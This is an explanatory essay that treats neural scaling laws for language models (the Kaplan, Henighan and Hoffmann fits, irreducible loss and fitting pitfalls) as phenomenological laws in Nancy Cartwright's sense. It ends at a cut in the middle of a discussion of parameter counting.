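# Phenomenological and fundamental laws: the status of neural scaling fits

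## What a neural scaling law is and why its status is disputed

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that gives a neural network's error as a function of the network's size, the amount of its training data or the computation used to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines scaling laws more loosely, as systematic relationships between these inputs and performance. The best-known examples concern language models, the networks behind chatbots, and developers use them to decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger network and more data. Few people doubt that the curves are useful, but there is much less agreement about what kind of knowledge they provide.

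### Training, size, data and compute

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight, and the weights largely determine the network's output for a given input. An algorithm sets the weights during training. It runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many thousands of times or more.

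N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Researchers have to choose which parameters to count. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) leaves out those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of words, because the curves came out much cleaner without them. Its networks ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion.

D is the amount of training data, which for language models is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Kaplan and colleagues collected about 23 billion tokens of text from web pages linked on Reddit and set aside 660 million of them for testing.

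C, the compute, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a standard language model it is roughly 6ND, if D counts every token that passes through the network. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections to the parameters takes about four more. A network with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. Researchers often state such totals in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is a day's work for a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations, so this example comes to about 1.4 petaflop-days. Because the formula ties N, D and C together, a fixed amount of compute can train a larger network on less text or a smaller one on more.

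### Test loss

The error in these laws is the test loss, the average prediction error on data outside the training set. Training data are excluded because a network can do well on its training text by memorising it.

For language models, the measure of error is the cross-entropy of the next token. At each position in a text, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (50,257 tokens in the work of Kaplan and colleagues). The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The model's loss is the average over many positions, measured in nats. A network that spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. A loss of 2.66 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned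 to the correct tokens is about one in fourteen.

### The general form

Most scaling laws in a single variable fit the pattern

L(x) = L∞ + a·x^(−b)

where x is N, D or C, and L(x) is the test loss at that scale. L∞ is the irreducible loss, the constant that the curve approaches as x grows without limit. The second term, a·x^(−b), is the reducible loss: the test loss minus the irreducible loss. The positive constant a sets how high the curve sits, and its value depends on the units of x. The exponent b sets how fast the reducible loss falls. A scaling fit is one such formula with its numbers filled in, for one family of models and one kind of data. The formula for size assumes that data is plentiful and the formula for data assumes a large enough network, since otherwise the scarcer input holds the loss up. The formula for compute assumes a good division between the two.

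*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) applies this form to images, video, mathematics problems and pairs of images and captions, and interprets its two terms. Some error is unavoidable because text and images are partly unpredictable. For example, both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable continuations of "she ordered a cup of". In this interpretation, L∞ estimates the entropy of the data, which measures this unpredictability, and the reducible loss measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. This interpretation assumes, as the paper states, that an infinitely large network with unlimited data would match the true distribution exactly. Without that assumption, L∞ is only the value at which the fitted curve levels off.

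The reducible loss follows a power law, meaning that it is proportional to a fixed power of x. Multiply x by any factor k and the reducible loss changes by the factor k^(−b), whether the starting point was a tiny network or an enormous one. Taking logarithms shows why these laws look so striking on a chart:

log(L(x) − L∞) = log a − b·log x

This is the equation of a straight line in log x, with slope −b. On logarithmic axes, the reducible loss follows that line for as long as the law holds. The total test loss does so only if L∞ is zero. Otherwise, its curve flattens towards L∞.

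The straightness therefore depends on having the right constant to subtract, and nobody can observe L∞ directly. Researchers have to estimate it from the same training runs that they use to find a and b. For language, Henighan and colleagues could not obtain a meaningful estimate even with results from the largest models they had, and their language formulas carry no constant at all. Kaplan and colleagues likewise fitted a pure power law to the whole loss, although they noted that performance must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. Later work put the constant back. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with two variables,

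L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

in which E plays the part of L∞ and should correspond to the entropy of natural text. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite network and for finite training.

### What a small exponent means

For language models, Kaplan and colleagues found very small exponents of about 0.050 for compute, 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data.

With an exponent of 0.05 for compute, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which removes 11 per cent of it. A hundredfold increase leaves 79 per cent. Halving the reducible loss requires a factor k such that k^(−0.05) = 1/2, which gives k = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 = 1,048,576, or about a million times the compute. For any exponent b the factor is 2^(1/b), so modest differences between exponents produce very large differences in the increase needed.

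| Scaling fit | Exponent | Ten times the scale multiplies the reducible loss by | Increase in scale that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, compute (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.050 | 0.89 | about 1,000,000 times |
| Language, parameters (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.076 | 0.84 | about 9,100 times |
| Language, data (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.095 | 0.80 | about 1,500 times |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels, compute (Henighan and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.79 | about 1,000 times |
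| Images of 8 × 8 pixels, compute (Henighan and colleagues) | 0.19 | 0.65 | about 38 times |

The usual chart makes it easy to miss how slowly loss falls as compute grows. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that the line in the original compute plot runs from corner to corner, although the horizontal axis covers many powers of ten and the vertical axis only about half of one. Along that line, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold. The essay calls this "poor but predictable scaling", which seems fair on both counts.

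A small change in loss can still go with a large change in what a model does. By the same essay's figures, GPT-3 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. If the exponent of 0.05 held throughout, each step would have cut the loss by only roughly a fifth, yet each brought a large improvement that users could plainly see. The scaling laws describe only loss, so how loss relates to ability is a separate problem.

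It also matters whether a claim is about the whole test loss or only its reducible part. The fit for images of 8 × 8 pixels has an irreducible loss of 3.13 nats per token. According to this fit, increasing compute from one petaflop-day to ten lowers the reducible loss from about 0.034 to 0.022, a fall of roughly a third, but lowers the whole test loss only from 3.164 to 3.152, a fall of 0.4 per cent. No amount of compute could halve the whole loss. In the language fits of Kaplan and colleagues, the distinction disappears only because they set the irreducible loss to zero. Text surely has some entropy, in which case their exponent of 0.05 describes the whole loss over the range they measured, and the reducible part must fall somewhat faster.

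The multiplying constants in a scaling law deserve less attention than the exponents. Kaplan and colleagues say that their constants depend on the vocabulary and tokenization and have no fundamental meaning. Much of the dispute is about whether the exponents have fundamental meaning.

### The dispute

Some researchers see neural scaling laws as mere curve fits. Researchers train a set of networks, plot the smooth decline in test loss, and fit a formula with a few adjustable numbers. The fit doesn't explain what happens inside a network, and it may not carry over to the next design, a caution that Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, drew from more than 50 studies. Others see the same curves as the most dependable findings in deep learning, which has few other quantitative laws. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a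 Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare them to the laws of Kepler and Boyle. The two camps disagree less about the facts than one might expect, since Simon and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows why test loss falls as a power law.

Much of the quarrel comes from running three questions together.

Whether a neural scaling law describes a real regularity is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Over a narrow range, almost any smooth decline looks like a power law, so a good match to the points used in the fit proves little. A real regularity should also hold for larger training runs not used in the fit, and when other teams repeat the work. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), for instance, reports that the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts poorly for runs with much more compute than the runs used to fit it.

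People disagree about whether a neural scaling law explains anything. For example, the compute formula of Kaplan and colleagues gives a loss of 2.66 at one petaflop-day and 2.37 at ten. One could say that the second model is better because it had ten times the compute and the exponent is 0.05. Some would accept this as an explanation because it identifies what made the difference and how much difference it made, while others would object that it only repeats the observation in general terms. More training runs will not settle the disagreement, because it depends on what one wants from an explanation.

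A scaling law is itself explained when its form or its exponent can be derived from stated assumptions about the data, the network or the training. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason for the power law in cross-entropy as still unclear. Several groups have attempted a derivation. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), for example, begins from a hypothesis about how much easier text becomes to predict as the preceding context grows. It is odd that researchers still cannot say why the outcome of training takes the form it does, because, as Simon and colleagues stress, nothing about the process is hidden. Kepler had to work out the motion of the planets from a distance, whereas deep learning researchers know the update rule exactly and can record every weight at every step.

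An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Boyle's law was a sound regularity long before anyone could derive it from the motion of molecules, and a flawless derivation can lead to a curve that no actual network follows. A critic who calls a scaling law a "mere curve fit" may mean that the pattern will break at the next scale, or only that nobody has explained it. A defender can answer the first objection, but not the second, by citing a record of successful predictions.

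Physicists call a law "phenomenological" when it describes what happens without deriving it from deeper theory. The term is a criticism if one thinks science should find out why things happen. But the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who contrasts these laws with the fundamental laws meant to explain them, holds that the descriptive laws come closest to being true of actual situations, which would make the term a compliment.

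## Cartwright's contrast between phenomenological and fundamental laws

In *How the Laws of Physics Lie*, Cartwright (1983) argued that the working formulas of engineers are often true, while the great equations of physics, such as Maxwell's for electricity and magnetism, are false if one reads them as descriptions of what happens. Many scientists and philosophers instead consider the equations deeper and treat the formulas as rough approximations to them. Cartwright agreed that the equations explain a great deal, but she claimed that they can do so only because they do not describe what happens.

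### Laws that describe and laws that explain

A drop of ink in still water spreads from where it is concentrated to where it is not. Fick's law, which dates from 1855, gives the rate:

J = −D·(∂c/∂x)

Here J is the flow of ink, c is its concentration, x is position, and D is a constant that depends on the two substances. The minus sign means that ink flows towards lower concentration. Engineers measure D and use the formula. In Cartwright's terms, this is a phenomenological law, as is Ohm's law for electric current, because it describes what happens in a particular kind of situation. A fundamental law, such as the law of gravitation or Schrödinger's equation in quantum mechanics, covers a very wide range of situations in abstract terms, and physicists use it to explain the narrower laws.

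Cartwright follows the usage of physicists, for whom a phenomenological law may concern things that nobody can see. Philosophers have often instead distinguished laws about what people can observe from laws about hidden things such as electrons. In *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws*, Cartwright (1994) counts knowledge of how neutral K-mesons, which are short-lived subatomic particles, decay as exact knowledge of how a concrete system behaves. The law of gravitation is fundamental even though it concerns visible things such as apples and planets.

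Her scepticism therefore differs from the better-known kind held by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who questions the grounds for believing in unobservable entities and in what theories claim about them. Cartwright, in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, one of the essays in the 1983 book, does not object to such entities. She thinks that well-tested causal claims about concrete processes can justify belief in electrons, but that the explanatory laws do not describe what electrons do. In *How the Laws of Physics Still Lie*, an interview in The Philosophers' Magazine, she said that her target was the truth of certain very abstract principles in physics and that she did not think she had ever called the book an attack on realism.

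### Snell's law, with and without its conditions

A ray of light bends when it passes from air into water. Snell's law relates the two angles, each measured from the perpendicular to the surface:

n₁·sin θ₁ = n₂·sin θ₂

The refractive index n is the speed of light in a vacuum divided by its speed in the medium. It is about 1.00 for air and 1.33 for water, so a ray that passes from air into water at 30 degrees from the normal continues at about 22 degrees.

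Cartwright, in *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much*, takes her statement of Snell's law from an optics textbook by Miles Klein, who gives it without qualification on page 21. He limits it to isotropic media, whose optical properties are the same in every direction, only some 500 pages later, when he derives it from the full electromagnetic theory of light. According to Cartwright, most media are anisotropic and generally produce two refracted rays, whereas the formula on page 21 gives only one. In calcite, for example, if the optic axis is perpendicular to the plane in which the light travels, a ray arriving from air at 30 degrees splits into one at about 17.6 degrees and another at about 19.7.

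Snell's law is true if it is restricted to isotropic media, but then it does not apply to calcite or anything else outside that condition. Physicists still keep the unrestricted version and extend the same reasoning to nearly isotropic media, where the two rays lie close together and close to the angle that Snell's formula gives. Cartwright argues that the restricted law does not justify this. Physicists have decided that the explanation for the ideal case also works for cases near it, and that decision goes beyond the facts they have established.

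On the covering-law account, to explain something is to deduce it from true laws. A defender of this account could answer that the unrestricted law may be shorthand for a complete law that nobody has found yet, and that using it is a bet that the complete law will give similar angles. Cartwright replies that anyone making this bet has only the promise of an explanation, since nobody can state or test the complete law. She adds that "God may have written just a few laws and grown tired," and sees no reason to assume that a complete law always exists.

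Electromagnetic theory covers both rays in calcite, so Cartwright's optics example is poor evidence that some cases have no exact law. It better supports her more modest claim that people explain things successfully before they have the exact law. She makes the same point with her garden. She planted camellias in composted manure that was still warm, knowing that camellias grow well in rich soil but that their roots cannot stand heat. Many of them died, and she explained the deaths by the heat of the soil. Her explanation is good even though there is no true law that camellias in hot, rich soil die, since some of them thrive.

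### Two bodies with mass and charge

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Coulomb's law gives the force between two charges as k·q₁·q₂/r², where k is another constant. Cartwright asks what the two laws describe when bodies have both mass and charge, as many do.

For two one-kilogram spheres a metre apart, the law of gravitation gives an attraction of about 6.7 × 10^−11 newtons. If each sphere also has a positive charge of 8.6 × 10^−11 coulombs, Coulomb's law gives a repulsion of the same size. The actual force between the spheres is then zero, and neither law gives that answer. In a hydrogen atom, the electric attraction between the proton and the electron is about 2 × 10^39 times the gravitational attraction, so the law of gravitation is not even approximately right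 about the force between them.

As with Snell's law, one can add a condition to the law of gravitation, so that the force is G·m₁·m₂/r² if no other forces are at work. Cartwright accepts this conditional law as true, but physicists need the law of gravitation for the very cases the condition excludes, in which gravity acts together with something else. To explain such a case, a physicist has to assume that gravity contributes what it would have contributed alone. The law must keep the same form in combination as in isolation, although what happens in combination is different. A law that explains such cases in this way therefore does not describe the combined effect. This trade-off between truth and explanatory power is at the centre of the 1983 book.

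Most physicists would answer that both forces are real and add as vectors. On this reading, the law of gravitation correctly describes one component, the force due to gravity. Cartwright calls the addition a metaphor. She argues that people add numbers when they calculate, but the only force that exists between the bodies is the resultant. John Stuart Mill had held that each cause has its full effect as part of the whole, so a body pushed north and east travels as far in each direction as the separate pushes would have carried it. Cartwright objects that a body moving steadily north-east never moves due north, and that a body pulled by two equal forces in opposite directions does not move at all, though on Mill's account it has moved both ways.

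Cartwright admits that people's intuitions about forces differ, and mechanics is probably her hardest case. If we remove the charge from the spheres, they attract each other with exactly the gravitational force the law gives, so it is tempting to say that this force was there all along.

This way out is not available in her second example. Physicists calculate the energy levels of carbon's ground state in stages. If they treat the repulsion from the inner electrons as an average, they get a single level. Using the exact electric repulsion gives three levels. Adding the interaction between each electron's spin and its orbital motion splits the lowest of those into three, which makes five, the number carbon actually has. The electric repulsion is supposed to produce three levels, but the lowest of those three is neither identical with any of the five nor part of one. Physicists can truthfully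 say only that there would be three levels if the electric repulsion were the only influence. Cartwright agrees that this conditional fact matters to the explanation of the five levels, but she denies that anyone has a good account of how a fact about circumstances that do not occur explains what does occur.

The philosopher Lewis Creary proposed that laws such as Coulomb's correctly describe influences, and that separate laws of action describe what the influences do when they combine. Cartwright finds this plausible for mechanics, which has a general rule for combining forces, but other sciences mostly lack one. Fick's law, for example, describes the flow caused by a difference in concentration. If the temperature also varies, that variation causes another flow, the Soret effect, and Fick's law alone gives the wrong answer. Physicists add a thermal diffusion term to the formula, but this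 does not tell them how to combine other pairs of causes. Onsager's 1931 theory was meant to supply a general method, but Cartwright, following the physicist Clifford Truesdell, judges it to be a collection of ad hoc techniques.

### What a derivation establishes

Defenders of fundamental laws can still point out that physicists derive phenomenological laws from them. If a derived law is accurate, that seems to be evidence for the premises.

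Cartwright has two objections. One starts from the fact that physicists often have several theoretical treatments of the same effect. An excited atom, for example, emits light over a narrow band of frequencies, because the excited state lasts only a limited time. Physicists can derive the width of the band in several ways, which make different assumptions about the atom and the radiation around it, and they choose whichever suits the problem. If the assumptions contradict each other, at most one of the treatments can be true. All of them explain the width, so explaining it cannot show that a treatment is true. By contrast, we do not accept causal explanations that contradict each other, such as that heat killed the camellias and that it had nothing to do with their deaths.

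The strength of this argument depends on whether the treatments really conflict. If they are only different approximations to a single equation, their variety is little evidence against that equation. The argument is much stronger where the treatments have no underlying equation in common.

Her other objection concerns corrections. A colleague in engineering told her that, by his estimate, available methods of statistical mechanics, the theory that is supposed to underlie diffusion and heat flow, could not treat 90 per cent of engineering systems. Engineers instead use the phenomenological formulas and adjust them to each case, often with measured coefficients. The extra term for the Soret effect is one such adjustment. Even when a calculation starts from fundamental laws, much of the final formula's accuracy may come from such adjustments, in which case it is weak evidence for those laws.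 In 1994 Cartwright still thought that derivations of concrete phenomena from abstract schemes were "generally shaky", although by then she was willing to grant them for the sake of argument.

Cartwright explains what a derivation does with her simulacrum account of explanation. A simulacrum is a likeness of something that lacks its substance. On this account, we explain a phenomenon by constructing a model of it that fits the framework of a theory, and then deriving counterparts of the phenomenological laws within the model. The fundamental laws are true of the objects in the model, while the phenomenological laws may be true of the real objects.

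Quantum mechanics illustrates Cartwright's point. To apply Schrödinger's equation, a physicist needs a Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression for the system's energy. Students learn Hamiltonians for a few idealised systems, such as a freely moving particle and a perfect oscillator. To treat a real material, the physicist builds a model from these systems, and the equation applies to that model. Only measurement can show whether the material behaves the same way. On this view, the laws are still useful because they give scientists a shared vocabulary for organising many different models, but this usefulness doesn't prove that the laws are true.

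### From false laws to a patchwork

Cartwright's view changed after the 1983 book. Needham (1991), in *Duhem and Cartwright on the Truth of Laws*, noticed that she toned down the antirealist language in her next book (1989) without giving up the thesis. There she put more weight on capacities, the stable tendencies of things to cause certain effects. In 1983 she had already considered reading the law of gravitation as a claim about the power of bodies to produce a force, whether or not that force occurs, but she doubted that any account of such powers was good enough to build on.

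By 1994 Cartwright had decided that she had been "deluded about the enemy" and that her real opponent was fundamentalism, the belief that laws established in special circumstances hold everywhere. She now allowed that mechanics might be literally true, but only of motions whose causes its models can represent.

Cartwright's example, which she took from the philosopher Otto Neurath, is a thousand-dollar bill that the wind sweeps across a city square. Newton's second law, F = ma, makes acceleration proportional to the total force. Mechanics provides a model for the force of gravity on the bill but none for the wind. A fundamentalist will insist that air molecules must exert forces on the paper and that the second law holds for the total, even if nobody can calculate it. Cartwright replies that this begs the question. She would accept the claim if somebody produced a good molecular model of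 the wind, systematic rules for assigning forces to it, and correct predictions of the bill's path. Without these, she thinks, the success of mechanics elsewhere shows that the theory is true in its domain, but not how large that domain is. Aeroplanes are not a counterexample, because engineers build them to fit the models that work.

Another of her examples concerns pulses of light in optical fibre. Pulses tend to broaden as they travel, until they overlap and the message is lost. Engineers avoid this with solitons, pulses that keep their shape because a second effect in the glass cancels the broadening. The cancellation requires a close match between the fibre and the laser, which the equipment available for the first tests in 1980 happened to provide. Someone who knew only those experiments might have thought stable pulses were a general property of low-loss fibre.

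Cartwright called the resulting picture a patchwork of laws, in which different systems of laws govern different domains and need not be systematically related. This also changed the status of phenomenological laws. In 1983 they were what remained when fundamental laws failed to describe what happens. In the patchwork, a system outside the reach of physics might instead follow a different set of highly abstract principles.

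### The replies

Hoefer's *For Fundamentalism* gives the most direct reply. It starts with hydrogen, for which physicists can solve Schrödinger's equation exactly. The solution gives the allowed energies as −13.6 electronvolts divided by the squares of the whole numbers. The drop from the third level to the second therefore releases about 1.9 electronvolts, the energy of the red light that hydrogen emits. Physicists don't have to assemble a model by guesswork, and Hoefer argues that talk of capacities does not help here, because the capacity of opposite charges to attract would lead one to expect the electron to fall into the proton.

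Hydrogen is a good case against the claim that fundamental equations never describe real things, though not quite as clean as Hoefer makes it. Its spectral lines have a fine structure that the simple equation leaves out, so even here the match is approximate. But physicists accounted for the fine structure with another equation, Dirac's, which fits Hoefer's view that mathematical laws are replaced only by better mathematical laws.

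Hoefer generalises from hydrogen to everything else. A hydrogen atom in a laboratory instrument is much the same as one in a living room, so the simplest hypothesis is that the same laws govern both. He also thinks Cartwright demands too much. To show that Schrödinger's equation holds inside a car engine, one would need the right Hamiltonian for exploding petrol, which is more than fundamentalists think anyone can provide. Confining a law to cases where people have demonstrated it would amount to refusing to generalise at all.

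Cartwright replied in print that her limit is wider than that. On her view, a theory holds wherever its concepts can correctly represent all the relevant features of a situation, inside the laboratory or outside it. Hydrogen atoms in different places are subject to different influences, and she doubts that quantum mechanics can represent all of these influences, so the appeal to simplicity assumes the point at issue. Her reply seems right, but she and Hoefer still disagree about how far to generalise from a success, and neither has a measurement that would decide it. Hoefer also concedes that he regards quantum mechanics and general relativity as false, and the laws he defends belong to a physics that nobody has written yet. He says in a note that if physics were already finished with its current theories, Cartwright's view would be the more accurate.

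*Reduction to the Fundamental*, a chapter of lecture notes on the dispute, objects that simple laws can produce disorderly behaviour. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, obeys Newton's mechanics but moves in a very complicated way, so the complexity of a banknote's fluttering does not by itself show that no simple laws govern it. The chapter also rejects the premise that we have no reason to believe a law without a direct test, because most scientific knowledge goes beyond what anyone has tested. The pendulum is a useful warning, but Cartwright's case rests on the lack of an adequate model, and the pendulum has one. The second objection refutes a stricter rule than the one she states in her reply to Hoefer.

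Spurrett, in *Fundamental Laws and the Completeness of Physics*, defends a moderate fundamentalism. He argues that even if every present law is false as a description, an accurate fundamental law may still be possible. Following the philosopher Roy Bhaskar, he also argues that shielding a single mechanism from interference in an experiment makes sense only if the mechanism also acts outside the laboratory, where other mechanisms obscure it. He compares this to a refrigerator light, which is off while the door is shut but keeps its capacity to come on.

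On this view, experiments showing how bodies fall in a vacuum, that air exerts forces, and that moving air can be turbulent together explain why nobody can plot the banknote's path in advance. Spurrett does not claim to have refuted Cartwright, and he says that both sides appeal to the same evidence. He generalises tendencies, which may never show up in the visible course of events. This concedes Cartwright's original point that fundamental laws do not describe what happens in ordinary conditions, and his tendencies closely resemble her capacities. Spurrett and Cartwright still disagree about how far these tendencies or capacities extend.

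Nugayev, in *How the Laws of Physics Can be Confronted with Experience*, agrees with Cartwright's criticism of the covering-law account but rejects her conclusion that the laws lie. Using V. S. Stepin's analysis of the structure of mature theories and episodes of theory change, including the transition from Lorentz to Einstein and Bohr, he argues that fundamental laws are tested against experience. This matters to anyone who suspects that no evidence can count against laws that are true only in models. It does less to show that the laws are true, because a law can replace a rival by having more useful models and still be false of every actual situation.

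### What follows for a fitted law

None of these replies gives a reason to think less of phenomenological laws. Fundamentalists want to add true fundamental laws to them, and Cartwright's opponents can agree with her that Fick's formula describes how ink spreads in still water. Physicists had both this formula and Boyle's law before they had a worked-out molecular theory to derive them from.

Neural scaling laws, such as the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to their language models, are also phenomenological in Cartwright's sense. On her view, their truth does not depend on having an accepted derivation. A result derived from an idealised network or an idealised kind of text would be true only of the idealisation.

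Cartwright's view still requires careful fitting. A phenomenological law is true only under certain conditions, and a fit to a set of points does not by itself show what they are. Fick's law fails when the temperature varies, and a scaling fit also depends on conditions, such as the data or the network design behind it. Theory can help identify these conditions, as it did in optics. Someone who knew only the formula on page 21 and had tried it on glass and water would not have known that it fails for calcite, though it would still have been true of glass and water.

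## Checking that the fitted curve is a real regularity

Whether a scaling fit accurately describes real networks depends partly on the choices researchers make in producing it, and different choices have led capable teams to contradictory results.

### The steps of a fit

To fit a scaling law, researchers train networks that differ in size, amount of training data, or both. Training runs are expensive, so there are few data points to fit. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Most of the papers that reported the number of points had fitted each law to fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 papers had trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters.

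The researchers also have to train every network about equally well. This depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the weights, and the best rate changes with network size. In the networks Li and colleagues trained themselves, it was 0.004 at 12 million parameters and 0.001 at a billion. When they used one rate for every size, the fitted law changed dramatically. A careless choice of rate makes some networks perform worse than they could, so the curve reflects differences in tuning as much as differences in size.

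The next thing to check is the formula. A power law for the whole loss has two fitted parameters, adding an irreducible loss makes three, and the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues for model size and data together has five. The wrong formula usually leaves a pattern in the errors, with measured losses below the fitted line in the middle of the range and above it at both ends.

A computer then searches for the parameter values that make the errors smallest. The search begins from a guess and improves it until no small change helps, so it can stop at a poor solution. If the answer depends on the guess, this may have happened, so some teams repeat the search from thousands of starting points. Others avoid the search by taking logarithms and fitting a straight line. Li and colleagues advise against this because the logarithm changes how much each error counts.

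The last step is to compare the formula with runs not used in the fit, preferably larger ones. Most of the surveyed papers report no meaningful check of this kind, and many leave out what others would need to run one. Of the 51 papers, 45 gave a quantified law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 published their analysis code, and 17 released their scores or trained networks.

### From Hestness to Kaplan

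Power-law learning curves predate today's language models. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) traces the power law plus a constant to a 1994 paper by Cortes and colleagues, who used it to relate a network's test error to the amount of training data. In 2001, Banko and Brill observed a power law in programs that choose between easily confused words.

The modern measurements begin with *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu. They tested machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition, and found that error fell as a power law in all four. They described the exponents as "yet to be explained by theoretical work". Because the four tasks have so little in common, this is good evidence that the general shape of the curve is not a quirk of one dataset.

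Kaplan and colleagues concentrated on language and went much further in scale. Their fits span eight powers of ten in compute and six in parameters, but only a little over two in data, so the data exponent of 0.095 was fitted over the narrowest range of the three. They saw no departure from the trend at the upper end. At the lower end, they left one-layer networks out of the compute fit, and their joint formula for model size and data failed for the smallest dataset, of about 20 million tokens. They also took models trained on their web text and tested them on other sources, including books and Wikipedia. The loss was higher on these sources, but it fell with model size at nearly the same exponent.

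Their paper fits several of the same quantities more than once, which gives an informal test of how stable the fits are. The size exponent was 0.076 in the fit for size alone, 0.076 in the joint fit for size and data, and 0.077 in a fit for size and training time. The data exponent rose from 0.095 in the fit for data alone to 0.103 in the joint fit, while its accompanying constant, D_c, fell threefold, from 5.4 × 10^13 tokens to 1.8 × 10^13. In the formula for data alone, D_c is the amount of data at which the loss would reach 1 nat, which is more than 2,000 times everything they had collected. Because that point is so far beyond the measured range, a slight change in the slope of the fitted line moves it by a large factor.

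### The missing constant

Kaplan and colleagues left out the irreducible loss because they saw no sign that their models were approaching it, and they inferred that it was far below the losses they had reached.

An invented curve shows what this choice can do. Suppose that the true law is L = 2 + x^(−0.3). At x = 1 the loss is 3, and at x = 1,000 it is 2.126. Someone who assumes a pure power law and draws a straight line through these two points on logarithmic axes gets a slope of

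(log 3 − log 2.126) / (log 1,000 − log 1) = (0.477 − 0.328) / 3 ≈ 0.05

The true exponent is 0.3, six times the fitted one. At x of about 3,400, only 3.4 times the largest x in the data, the fitted line drops below 2, a loss the true curve never reaches. At x of a million, the line predicts a loss of 1.51, but the true loss is 2.016.

With points across the whole range, a careful researcher would notice the mistake, because halfway along the logarithmic axis the line gives 2.53 and the curve 2.35. But if the points run only from 100 to 1,000, the line through the ends has a slope of 0.025, one-twelfth of the true value, and misses the curve by just 0.01 in the middle. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their losses varied by roughly 0.02 from one random starting point to another, and noise of that size would hide the bend. The slope also changes along the curve, from 0.079 between 1 and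 10 to 0.046 between 10 and 100. A true power law would have the same slope everywhere, so a changing exponent is a sign that the formula is missing something.

Adding the constant creates a different problem, because a lower floor can offset a smaller exponent. Between 100 and 1,000, a curve with a floor of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.19 stays within 0.004 of the true curve, so no realistic set of runs over that range could distinguish them.

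Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, show the same effect in real networks. They fitted loss against size, with and without a constant, for six Pythia models that were all trained on 300 billion tokens. Omitting the constant nearly halved the exponent and raised the mean squared error almost tenfold. They say that in practice leaving it out can easily understate the exponent by more than a factor of two, and they expect that this also affects the exponent of 0.07 that Henighan and colleagues reported for language.

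Prediction is better evidence for the constant than fit, because an extra adjustable number always improves the fit to the data used to fit it. Caballero and colleagues fitted several formulas to the losses of language models on smaller training sets, then compared the predictions with losses on larger ones. The errors below are root mean squared errors in the logarithm of the loss, and they are small enough to read as percentages.

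| Parameters in the language model | Power law without a constant | Power law with a constant | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 0.64% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| 134 million | 1.43% | 0.15% | 0.09% |
| 262 million | 1.55% | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| 453 million | 1.65% | 0.07% | 0.06% |
| 1.07 billion | 1.71% | 0.17% | 0.10% |

The constant cuts the error by a factor of between about 10 and 22. This is the clearest correction in the whole literature.

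### Why Hoffmann and Kaplan disagreed

The next major measurement contradicted Kaplan and colleagues on how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and training data. They had found that, for compute C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27. By that rule, a developer with a thousand times the compute should use a model about 155 times as large and only 6.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models and concluded that both should grow at about the same rate, which in this example means roughly 32 times each. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained with about the same compute on much less text.

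Both teams had smooth curves, so smoothness could not show which was right. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed to differences in procedure, including the learning-rate schedule. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and Kaplan and colleagues mostly used one schedule of 250,000 steps. Partway through such a run the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than it would be in a run planned to finish at that point. Kaplan and colleagues had checked that the schedule made little difference at convergence, but they advised stopping well before convergence.

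How parameters are counted matters at least as much. Most of the parameters in a small network are embeddings, the vocabulary parameters that Kaplan and colleagues left out of their count. A two-layer network with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has about 3.2 million embedding parameters and 98,000 other parameters at a width of 64, and about 103 million embedding parameters and 101 million others at a width of 2,048. Between these widths, the size of the network therefore grows about a thousandfold without the embeddings but only about 61-fold with them. The choice of count does not affect the loss, but it changes the slope of loss against size and the rate at which the best size appears to grow with compute.

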